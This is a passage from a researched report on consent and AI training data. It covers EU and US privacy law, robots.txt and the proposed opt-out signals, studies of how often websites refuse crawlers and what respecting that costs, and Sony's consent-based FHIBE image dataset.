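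### Notice, sensitive data and the right to object

An organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must normally tell that person within a month who holds it, why, where it came from and what their rights are. The EDPB accepts that an organisation that scrapes data may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must then protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information. A page on the company's website can meet this duty, but few of the people whose data was scraped will see it, because they are unlikely to visit the site of a company they have never heard of.

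The GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects unless a specific exception applies. The organisation needs this exception in addition to its legal ground. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted this second exception narrowly, requiring that the person had clearly chosen to show the information to an unlimited audience. It may cover a patient's public blog, but not a leaked hospital file.

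Ordinary photographs don't automatically fall into these categories. A picture of a face becomes biometric data when a program processes it in a way that can uniquely identify the person. The same street photograph can therefore require an exception in a face-recognition dataset but not in one used to train a model to recognise bicycles.

No filter catches every mention of an illness in a billion pages, so a strict reading of the prohibition on processing sensitive data would make large-scale scraping almost impossible. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a search engine must respect the prohibition within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means acting when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can apply to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, provided the scraper takes measures against collecting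 and spreading it, and it asks for a case-by-case analysis. The comparison is weak for a curator who publishes a dataset, because the curator distributes copies of the data, while a search engine links to pages that others control.

If an organisation relies on legitimate interest to use someone's data, that person can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override those reasons. A successful objection normally also gives the person a right to have their data erased, as does unlawful use of the data. Scientific researchers can refuse erasure if it would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. An organisation that can't tell which records belong to the person only has to use extra data to find them if the person supplies it, so someone who objects to being in a face dataset may have to send in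 another picture of their face.

### What the draft guidelines leave out

The EDPB's draft does not cover public bodies, or data brokers that scrape data for others to use but don't intend to train models themselves. A public university that releases a scraped dataset for others to use could fall outside the draft on both grounds. The GDPR still applies to the university, but the university gets less guidance than the companies that download its dataset.

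In October 2026, the US privacy group EPIC objected to the omission of brokers. Brokers often sell scraped data for many purposes, so a developer may buy data without anyone having limited what was collected or assessed the risks. This point is sound, and applies equally to nonprofit and academic curators. EPIC also wants the EDPB to declare that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful. That demand is harder to reconcile with the court decisions, in which the courts left room for commercial interests and judged each use on its facts.

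Developers' supporters see the uncertainty itself as the problem. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a Brussels think tank report published shortly before the draft guidelines, says that doubts about legitimate interest have hindered European AI development. It adds that developers and data subjects sometimes want the same thing, for example when more varied data makes a model less biased or better at handling a smaller language. This overlap is a reason to allow some uses, but a speaker of a small language may want a better chatbot and still object to a company copying their family blog.

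### The proposed Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The article named legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI systems. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected the article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. But Tar and Newman (2026), of the news service MLex, found that language supporting legitimate interest had returned in the text of 21 May. The governments' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October that included the provision, renumbered as Article 88bis.

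| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training without consent | Possible under legitimate interest, but disputed | Law names legitimate interest as a ground | Law names legitimate interest as a ground |
| Right to object | For reasons relating to the person's situation | Unconditional | As now |
| Sensitive data left in training data | Needs an existing exception | New exception | New, narrow exception |
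| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | As now, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that an organisation would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because the proposed article refers to the existing legitimate-interest rule. The training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and an organisation that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A curator who publishes a dataset couldn't use that alternative, because publishing gives the data to third parties.

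The Austrian privacy group noyb reads the article very differently. Its *AI* (2026) calls the article "digital expropriation" and says companies' commercial interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. This overstates the article's effect if the balancing test remains. However, noyb is right that the GDPR already contains the Council's main safeguards, the right to object and the duty to take suitable technical and organisational measures. The teachers' union federation ETUCE objected more carefully to a leaked September draft. Its *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) argues that naming AI development in the law could create a presumption that such uses are valuable, and so tilt each balancing test against students and teachers. Judges would have to decide how much weight to give the new article.

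The article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, could matter just as much. Cornelißen explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A developer who bought coded interviews might then argue that the GDPR didn't apply. That argument would be hard to sustain if an AI agent could identify the speakers.

None of this was law by early December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookies and trade secrets rather than AI training. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month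 cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). A separate law from the same package, already in force, postponed the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change the legal grounds for using personal data.

Some compliance professionals oppose the change even though it would simplify their work. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent and 20% were in favour. The survey is small and covers a single industry. Until a final text takes effect, a curator has to apply the GDPR as it stands.

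### Public information and biometric data in US state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have passed their own, and these typically exclude "publicly available" information. California's law covers larger businesses and certain others that deal in personal data. It excludes government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also excludes information that a person disclosed to someone without restricting it to a specific audience, if the recipient then makes it available. If the bride posts the wedding picture, a company could argue that the guest had shown their face to her without such a restriction. In Europe, the same company would have to pass the three-part test.

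Biometric laws can require consent for measuring faces in photographs. A 2008 Illinois law requires a private company to tell people in writing why it is collecting their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry and how long it will keep the data, and to get their written release. The law excludes photographs themselves, but several courts have held that it covers face measurements taken from them. The law has no exception for pictures already online. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

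Illinois residents sued IBM under this law after it measured the faces in almost a million Flickr pictures for a research dataset. In 2020 a federal court let their main claim go ahead. Related claims against Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, failed in 2022 because the companies' relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois. Whether the law applies to a curator can thus depend on where the people and the computers are.

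An amendment to Texas's biometric law, in force since January 2026, says that people haven't consented to a commercial face scan just because their picture is online, unless they made it public themselves. The wedding guest therefore keeps a protection that someone who posts a self-portrait may lose. But the amendment also exempts biometric data used to develop AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular individual. A company could train a program to estimate age from the guest's face without consent, but would need consent to train one for recognising people.

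### Why a copyright ruling does not settle consent

Copyright law covers only whether a developer needs the rights holder's permission to copy a work. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced parts of its articles, and a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training on such articles counts as copying them and whether an exception for text and data mining permits it. An Advocate General, who gives the court non-binding advice, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. If the publisher wins, it can refuse the use or sell a licence. Even if Google wins and needs no licence from the publisher, it still needs a legal ground for using any personal data in the articles. The article at the centre of the case was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and neither outcome would settle whether anyone should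 have asked for the singer's consent.

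## Finding and respecting refusals

A news publisher that doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles can say so in a file that crawlers read. A photographer can stamp a notice across a picture. A guest in a wedding photograph usually can't do either, because they don't control the website or the image file. Curators therefore have to look for refusals in several places, and some people who would refuse have no way to do so.

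### How people and websites refuse

The most widely used method is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated crawlers may copy. Suppose the operator of the addiction support forum publishes this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

In the first rule, the operator asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away from the whole site. In the second, the operator asks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to stay out of the members' pages only. The asterisk stands for all other crawlers, which may copy everything. Anthropic's ClaudeBot may copy the members' pages because the operator didn't name it. An operator who wants to refuse all AI training this way has to know every crawler's name and keep adding new ones.

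The file is a request, and crawlers can ignore it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but others may not. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

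Google says that robots.txt covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes*. But Google treats one name in the file, Google-Extended, as a statement about how content may be used. A site operator who blocks it keeps pages out of Gemini's training without removing them from Google Search. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended* that blocking it doesn't keep pages out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results.

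The other methods differ in who can use them and how much they can express.

| Method | Who refuses | What the refusal can cover | Does a curator see a refusal made after the crawl? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Website operator, for everyone whose material is on the site | Particular crawlers and parts of the site | Only by reading the file again |
| Terms of service | Website operator, for the whole site | Any purpose, described in ordinary prose | Only by reading the terms again |
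| "noai" tag in a page's code | Website operator | One page | Only by fetching the page again |
| Copyright notice or watermark | Usually the photographer or a picture agency | One picture, seldom with any mention of AI | Only by downloading the picture again |
| Opt-out registry | Anyone who registers | Single works or whole websites | Yes, by checking the current list |

A registry is the only one of these methods that people can use without controlling the website or the image file. The best known came from Spawning, a company that artists helped to found. Its website Have I Been Trained? let artists search LAION-5B for their pictures and mark the ones they wanted developers to leave out. Stability AI agreed to honour these requests for a later version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. But a registry works only if developers choose to consult it, and artists have to know it exists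 and search for their own work among billions of pictures.

### The spread of refusals

Website operators began to refuse AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the change across 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large datasets for training language models. The researchers selected about 4,000 domains because they supplied the most text, and chose the other 10,000 at random. They used archived copies to read each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They measured the text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

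In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from domains that completely shut out at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the figure was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Restrictions were more common in terms of service, which limited crawling on sites that supplied 45% of C4's tokens.

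Not every developer lost this much, because a domain counted even if it blocked only one crawler. Among C4's largest domains, operators had shut OpenAI out of 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl out of 13.3% each, and Meta out of 4.1%. Many operators probably knew the name of OpenAI's crawler but not Meta's, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than that they trusted Meta so much more.

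In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked CCBot, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot, as did 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets. Fewer than 0.2% of sites used the "noai" tag. These are shares of websites, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 shares of tokens.

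In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) checked 569 start-ups' websites in October 2026 and found that only 18 (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler, while 467 mentioned no AI crawler. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. Start-ups generally want people to find them, so some of the 467 may have been happy to let AI companies in. Others may never have thought about it, and nobody can tell which from a site's robots.txt file.

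### Refusals in CommonPool

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for refusals in CommonPool, the image dataset in which an earlier audit had found passports and résumés. They managed to download 4.8 million images with English captions from one smaller version of the dataset and 47.7 million from another. They looked for copyright notices in the captions, in any writing inside the images, and in the copyright field of the image files. They also read the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 web domains that hosted the most images.

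| Possible refusal | Images examined | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice or claim | 47.7 million | 2.6%, or about 122 million in the full dataset |
| Watermark | 955, checked by eye | 11% (range 9–13%) |
| Terms that forbid scraping | 2.1 million from the 50 largest hosts | 60% |
| robots.txt that completely blocks GPTBot | The same 2.1 million | About 26% |
| robots.txt that completely blocks CCBot | The same 2.1 million | About 15% |

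The different kinds of notice rarely appeared on the same image. In the smaller version, 123,096 images carried a copyright notice somewhere, but only 10,585 had one in the caption. A curator who searched only the captions, which is the easiest check, would have missed 91% of the images with notices. Software can't yet find watermarks reliably. On the 955 images, the best program missed about 40% of the watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had none.

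Hosts' terms and robots.txt files also contradicted each other. Hosts whose terms forbade scraping supplied 60% of the images, and only 26% came from hosts whose robots.txt files completely blocked GPTBot. At least a third of the images must therefore have come from hosts that forbade scraping in their terms but did not completely block GPTBot. A curator who reads only robots.txt would conclude that those hosts had no objection.

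Some of these figures overstate how many people refused. A copyright notice is a claim of ownership, and a photographer who is happy to let others reuse a picture may still add one. Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the company storing each image, which often did not run the website that displayed it. Nearly half of the 2.1 million images were on hosting and delivery services such as Amazon's. CommonPool lists the address of each image but not of the page it came from, so nobody can look up the page's terms. The researchers recommend that curators publish both addresses.

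Many of the refusals probably came after Common Crawl had collected the pages. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, yet 313,920 of the images came from hosts that now block it completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that these hosts changed their files after the crawl. Common Crawl may also have copied a page from one host when the image was on another that had already refused. The refusals that name GPTBot certainly came later, because OpenAI didn't announce that operators could block it until August 2023, four months after CommonPool's release. Anyone who downloads the images today can respect those refusals, though CommonPool's curators couldn't have.

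But downloaders can easily miss these refusals. The program that fetches CommonPool's images doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot, so rules that name those crawlers don't formally apply to it. A researcher could follow every rule in the file and still train a model on pictures whose host had tried to keep them out of AI training.

### Attempts to agree on one signal

Operators could refuse more easily if one entry covered every AI developer. On 30 October 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed adding such an entry to robots.txt:

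```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a purpose instead of a crawler, so the operator doesn't need to know who is crawling. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the same day. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the entry from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while Anthropic has begun work but hasn't given a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says it will keep its existing crawler controls. Meta hasn't committed to supporting the entry.

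The proposal is one person's draft submission, not a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on AI preferences for almost two years, but the group hasn't adopted the draft. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that it could become the usual method anyway because the companies behind it are so large.

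The working group's own drafts are further along, but the group has repeatedly missed its deadlines. In 2025 it moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as "back to square one" in November 2025, after it failed to agree on an earlier text. By November 2026, Cooper writes, members had nearly settled what counts as AI training and had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. They were still arguing about other uses, such as a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question.

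The exact wording matters to a curator. The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as using material to adjust a model "that is used to generate synthetic content". Training a face-recognition program on wedding photographs would fall outside this definition, because the program only compares faces. An operator could therefore refuse AI training without refusing the use that the people in the pictures may fear most.

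Under Keller and Thomson's draft, when two statements about the same material conflict, the stricter one takes priority, though a contract can override both. When there is no statement, the answer is "unknown", and each developer decides what to do. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, reads Kelley's proposal as treating training as permitted unless a publisher objects. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, also quotes Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, who calls the entry "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying scraped material from others or using Common Crawl.

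### What respecting refusals costs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without the sites that refuse would be much worse, as developers sometimes worry. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text from Common Crawl, and made a second version without the pages that robots.txt files closed to AI crawlers as of January 2025. They removed these pages even if Common Crawl had copied them years earlier, when it was allowed to. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens of text from each version.

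The two models averaged about the same on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, with 42.8% for the model trained without text from sites that had refused and 42.5% for the other. When the researchers removed a further 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, the average was 42.6%. The researchers think that other websites had repeated much of the missing information. The filtered text still contained long passages from the New York Times, mostly because other sites had republished them. This helps explain why the scores barely changed, but it also means that a publisher's refusal doesn't keep its articles out of the data once others have copied them.

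The model trained without data from sites that had refused did worse at answering questions about facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. Medicine was the only specialist subject in which the researchers found a consistent loss. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that had not refused, and continued its training with and without the medical sites that had. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. The differences are small, but they matter to someone building a medical model, because a few large publishers control much of the medical literature.

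It is harder to say what a much larger model would lose. On some of the general tests, even the model trained on everything barely beat guessing, scoring, for example, 20.8% on a test with five possible answers per question and 52.2% on one with two. Such tests could hardly have revealed any harm from removing 8% of the text. A larger model can learn rarer facts, which may appear only on sites that refuse. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size or as more sites opt out.

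Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, shows that developers can respect refusals at a larger scale. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters. Its developers, who included several of the same researchers, also applied websites' robots.txt refusals retroactively, removing those sites' pages from older crawls. They didn't train a model of the same size on the unfiltered text, so Apertus doesn't show how much performance was lost by respecting the refusals.

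Applying today's refusals to old pages respects the wishes of website operators who had no reason to object before they heard of AI training. But the method can go wrong when a domain changes hands, because the new owner's file determines how the previous owner's writing is treated. It also can't help people whose websites have closed, because they no longer have a file in which to refuse.

### Opt-out as a substitute for consent

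The main advantage of an opt-out system is that curators can run one. A program can read a million robots.txt files even when curators can't ask everyone in a dataset for permission. Respecting refusals has almost no measured effect on the performance of general-purpose models, so developers have little excuse for ignoring the refusals they find. Opting out is a realistic choice for a newspaper with lawyers and technical staff.

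Most other people can't refuse so easily. They would have to know that someone is collecting their material, learn which signal that collector reads, and control the place where the signal goes. Even among the million most visited websites, only 55.6% had a robots.txt file. A member of the support forum depends on its operator to refuse for them, and an operator who wants to sell the posts has a reason not to. Longpre and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that a site without restrictions has consented. Lee and colleagues go further and recommend opt-in, under which a curator uses only what people have agreed to share.

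An opt-in rule for the whole web, however, would close off most of it, and not only to AI companies. *terms.txt* repeats a warning from *Consent in Crisis* that publishers can't use robots.txt to block commercial training crawlers without also blocking crawlers that work for archives or researchers. By 2024, operators of C4's largest domains had shut the Internet Archive out of 3.2% of those domains' tokens and Common Crawl out of 13.3%. Common Crawl is the greater loss for small research groups, which can't afford to crawl the web themselves.

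Large companies can pay for access that publishers otherwise refuse. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde let OpenAI's crawlers in while refusing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. A university that can't afford such an agreement has to do without the articles. A November 2025 submission to the IETF warned that preference signals could also quietly restrict lawful uses by teachers, small creators and people with disabilities.

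Refusals also change the mix of data that remains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual accuracy blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Blocking may not be the only cause of this drop. Over a similar period, the share of text that a program rated as educational rose slightly.

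These effects are a good argument for exceptions based on purpose. An archive can preserve a page for historians without giving it to developers, and a university can study refused pages without publishing them. The working group once considered similar exceptions. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) named archives, schools and accessibility services as cases in which someone might set a refusal aside, but the August 2026 draft no longer includes them.

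How far a curator can rely on the absence of a refusal depends on the material. It is reasonable for a start-up's marketing pages, because the company wrote them for as many readers as possible and controls the robots.txt file in which it could refuse. But on an addiction support forum, a robots.txt file that allows crawling may just be the software's default setting, so the curator would still need to ask the members.

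## Collecting data with consent, and what it costs

A curator can recruit people and ask for their consent instead of searching existing material for refusals. Sony AI, a research arm of the electronics company, did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) explain how they made it and, unusually for this field, what it cost.

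Developers use FHIBE to test whether computer-vision programs work equally well for different groups of people. Before FHIBE, companies usually had to run such tests on pictures of people who had never agreed to this use. Alice Xiang, who led the project, calls this a catch-22 in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), because developers had to rely on badly sourced data to make their models more ethical. Her team compared FHIBE with 27 datasets used for fairness tests. The makers of only four mentioned getting consent from the people pictured, and seven of the 27 had since been withdrawn.

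### Recruitment, disclosure and pay

Sony hired data vendors, firms that recruit crowdworkers. It told them not to reward participants for bringing in friends. It also told them not to help anyone sign up, beyond ordinary technical support, so that people wouldn't feel rushed through the consent form. Participants had to be adults, and Sony excluded anyone whose illness or disability might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse. Xiang told AIhub that pictures of children would have made the dataset more useful, but collecting them raised complicated questions about privacy and rights.

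*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists what vendors had to tell people in the invitation. They had to explain that the project aimed to help AI systems work more fairly for diverse people, and that participants' pictures and demographic details would be public but their names and email addresses wouldn't. They also had to give the pay range and a contact for questions, and warn that someone might misuse the pictures for deepfakes, political purposes or catfishing (deceiving people with a false identity). Sony checked the vendors' project pages to make sure that people could read the important points before putting any time into the work.

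Everyone recognisable in a FHIBE picture had to sign a consent form, including 417 people who appeared beside the main participant. The form covered the sharing of facial and biometric data, the purposes of the dataset, and the transfer of data to countries with weaker privacy law. The copyright owner had to sign a separate agreement.

Asking people also produced better information about them. FHIBE's participants described their own skin tone, hair, ancestry and pronouns, so they knew what the dataset would record about them. In the celebrity dataset CelebA, someone other than the person pictured decided which faces to label "chubby". FHIBE's participants could also decline to answer the most sensitive questions, and Sony publishes figures on disability, pregnancy, height and weight only in aggregate.

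Sony required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. Median pay for the people pictured was 12 times the applicable minimum. This probably wasn't an undue influence in the *Belmont Report*'s sense, because the work was short, the sums were small in absolute terms, and anyone who later withdrew could keep the money. But 71.5% of the pictures come from lower-middle-income countries, and some participants may have accepted the risk of a deepfake mainly because they needed the money.

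An outside institutional review board approved the project before collection began and judged the risk minimal. Hutiri and Hoag compare the risk to that of posting pictures on social media. This slightly understates it, because pictures on social media don't usually come with a file stating the person's age, ancestry and nationality.

### Painting out bystanders and looking for fraud

People in the background of the pictures had not signed consent forms. Sony used an image generator to replace their whole bodies with plausible scenery, because a tattoo or birthmark can identify someone even if their face is blurred. It also replaced number plates, identity cards and similar details. Staff then checked every image by eye. About 10% of the pictures needed some repainting, and the researchers found no significant difference in models' performance on four tasks before and after the repainting.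 The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which its makers had trained on pictures scraped from the web.

Sony collected 28,703 images and kept 36% of them.

| Why Sony removed images | Number removed |
|---|---|
| Poor quality, or not what Sony had specified | 6,868 |
| Problems with a consent or copyright form | 5,855 |
| Signs that the sender might not be the person pictured | 3,848 |
| Other reasons, such as too many pictures of one group | 1,814 |

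(The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others.)

Sony chose its vendors partly for their ability to collect consent, but a fifth of the images they sent still came with faulty paperwork. A curator who relies on a vendor's assurance that everyone has signed should expect some forms to be missing or wrong.

The suspected fraud is more troubling, because someone who submits a stranger's photograph can also sign the consent form. Sony searched the web for copies of the pictures, but the search tool found few matches for images of people, and 62% of its matches were false. Staff therefore looked for other clues, such as a landmark in the background that contradicted the stated location. They then investigated a random sample of 400 of the 2,017 people who remained and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. If that rate holds for the rest, FHIBE may still include roughly 55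 people whose pictures are also online. Some of them may have sent in their own pictures, but others may not know that they are in the dataset.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices encouraged some of the fraud. Vendors offered more for pictures of people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as them. The minimum wage varied by country, which rewarded people for claiming to live somewhere richer. Participants could also send in old photographs, which made the dataset more varied but let cheats submit pictures they had found. Photographing people in a studio would have prevented most of the fraud, but the pictures would have been less natural.

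### Restrictions on use, and withdrawal

FHIBE's terms let people use the pictures to test models, but to train them only when developing methods for detecting or reducing bias. Users may not try to identify anyone or to infer traits such as religion, and may not use the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. Users had to register with their name, organisation and intended use before downloading it, so Sony knows who has promised to respect these limits.

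A participant can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Sony confirms their identity, removes their pictures within 30 days, and looks for replacements showing someone similar in age, ancestry and pronouns. It then releases a new version of the dataset and emails every registered user, asking them to delete the old one. Sony will keep a person's data for no more than 20 years, even if they never withdraw.

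The withdrawal procedure has limits, which participants had to accept when they signed. Withdrawing doesn't undo research already published or software already built with the pictures. The procedure also depends on users following instructions, since Sony can email them but can't inspect their computers. In October 2026 Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended all earlier licences and ordered everyone who had downloaded the dataset from Sony to delete every copy. Few curators of scraped datasets could give such an order, because they don't know who has their data.

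### The price of a picture

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, which Xiang and colleagues report as $10.75 for each of the 28,703 images. Sony kept 10,318 of them, so the cost per image kept was about $29.90. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to about $73.50 per image kept. This total excludes the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

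If the collection rates stayed the same, larger datasets would cost:

| Images needed | If every picture were usable ($10.75) | If as many were unusable as in FHIBE ($29.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10.75 million | $29.9 million |
| 1 billion | $10.75 billion | $29.9 billion |
| 12.8 billion, the size of CommonPool | $138 billion | $383 billion |

A large company could afford to collect a million pictures, but a university department probably couldn't. A billion pictures would also require 100 million people under Sony's limit of ten pictures of each person, even if everyone sent in ten and none were rejected.

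The rates wouldn't stay exactly the same. Sony's team had to invent much of its procedure, which others can now copy. A curator could also save money by asking for less detail about each picture. GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 photographs that doesn't feature people, cost $1.08 per image, not counting researchers' time. But Sony relied heavily on staff who looked at each picture, and that work grows with the dataset. People from rare groups also become more expensive to recruit once the easiest volunteers have taken part.

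### How asking changed who and what is in the pictures

A dataset made with consent contains only people whom the curator could ask and who agreed. FHIBE's materials were all in English, and participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions about English correctly, with one retry. This rule protected consent, because people can't agree to a form they can't read, but it also excluded most of the world's adults, even those willing to take part. Translating the form would have been fairer, but the curators would have had to check that it meant the same thing in every language.

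Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states that are home to more than a quarter of Americans: California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for leaving out the four states. Illinois and Texas have laws on face measurements, and Sony probably wanted to avoid the risk of lawsuits. If so, laws meant to give people control over how their face data is used may have kept residents of those states out of a dataset that asked for consent.

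Recruiting let Sony look for people whom scrapers tend to miss. Africa supplied 44.7% of FHIBE's images and Europe 4.4%, compared with an estimated 3.0% and 34.2% in COCO, a widely used set of scraped pictures. But FHIBE still included few older people, and only 0.3% of its images came from the poorest countries.

FHIBE's pictures vary less than scraped ones. Xiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which is higher when the items in a collection differ more from one another. FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with between 86 and 151 for three datasets made without consent, and 29 and 42 for two others whose subjects had consented. People in FHIBE tend to stand near the centre of the picture and close to the camera, with most of their body in view.

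Consent only partly explains this. Sony's specifications allowed no more than two participants in a picture, required a clearly visible head, and asked for the whole body in most images. A curator could get consent for messier photographs, but would need another form for each additional person.

The tidiness matters because models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets for many tasks. A developer who relied on FHIBE alone might therefore overestimate how well a program will recognise people in a crowded street at night. The choice of pictures can also reverse a finding about bias. On FHIBE, models were better at detecting people with darker skin, whereas on the scraped dataset FACET they were better at detecting people with lighter skin. For one model, the difference in FHIBE disappeared when the researchers compared only pictures in which most of the body was visible.

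FHIBE's detailed labels made that explanation and several others possible. For example, three face-recognition models did worse on people who use "she", largely because these people's hairstyles varied more between pictures. A developer who knows this can make the model less sensitive to hair without collecting thousands more images of women's faces.

### Why FHIBE does not settle the question of training data

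Researchers can discover that a face detector fails on bald men by testing it on a few thousand well-chosen pictures, but training a detector with current methods takes far more. Xiang and colleagues write that researchers still have to find an ethical way to collect data at the scale training requires. Several of the models they tested were trained on scraped pictures, including two of the face-recognition programs, which were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs taken from the web.

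Consent is also easier to obtain and respect when the data is used only for testing. The purpose is simpler to explain, and if a participant withdraws, a tester can delete their picture and rerun the test. Removing a picture's influence from a trained model is much harder.

Xiang is hopeful that the gap can narrow. She told AIhub that developers may learn to train good models on less data while curators learn to collect more of it ethically, so that the two might "meet in the middle". FHIBE supports her hope about curators by showing that ethical collection can work at all, but it provides no evidence about whether developers can train good models on less data.

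### Donated voices

People will sometimes give away training data if doing so is easy and they care about the purpose. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 to gather recordings for speech recognition. *Common Voice*, a 2019 paper on the project, explains that Mozilla started it because the training data that existed was expensive, and most languages had none. Volunteers read short public-domain sentences aloud, and other volunteers check whether the recordings match the text.

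Mozilla Common Voice has collected training data on a useful scale with consent. Its first release contained 1,368 hours in 19 languages, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025). By December 2025 it had 38,932 hours in 289 languages, and volunteers had checked 25,886 of those hours, according to the project's *Release live* (2025). The speakers all chose to record themselves for a speech dataset, and the project's makers intend the data for training.

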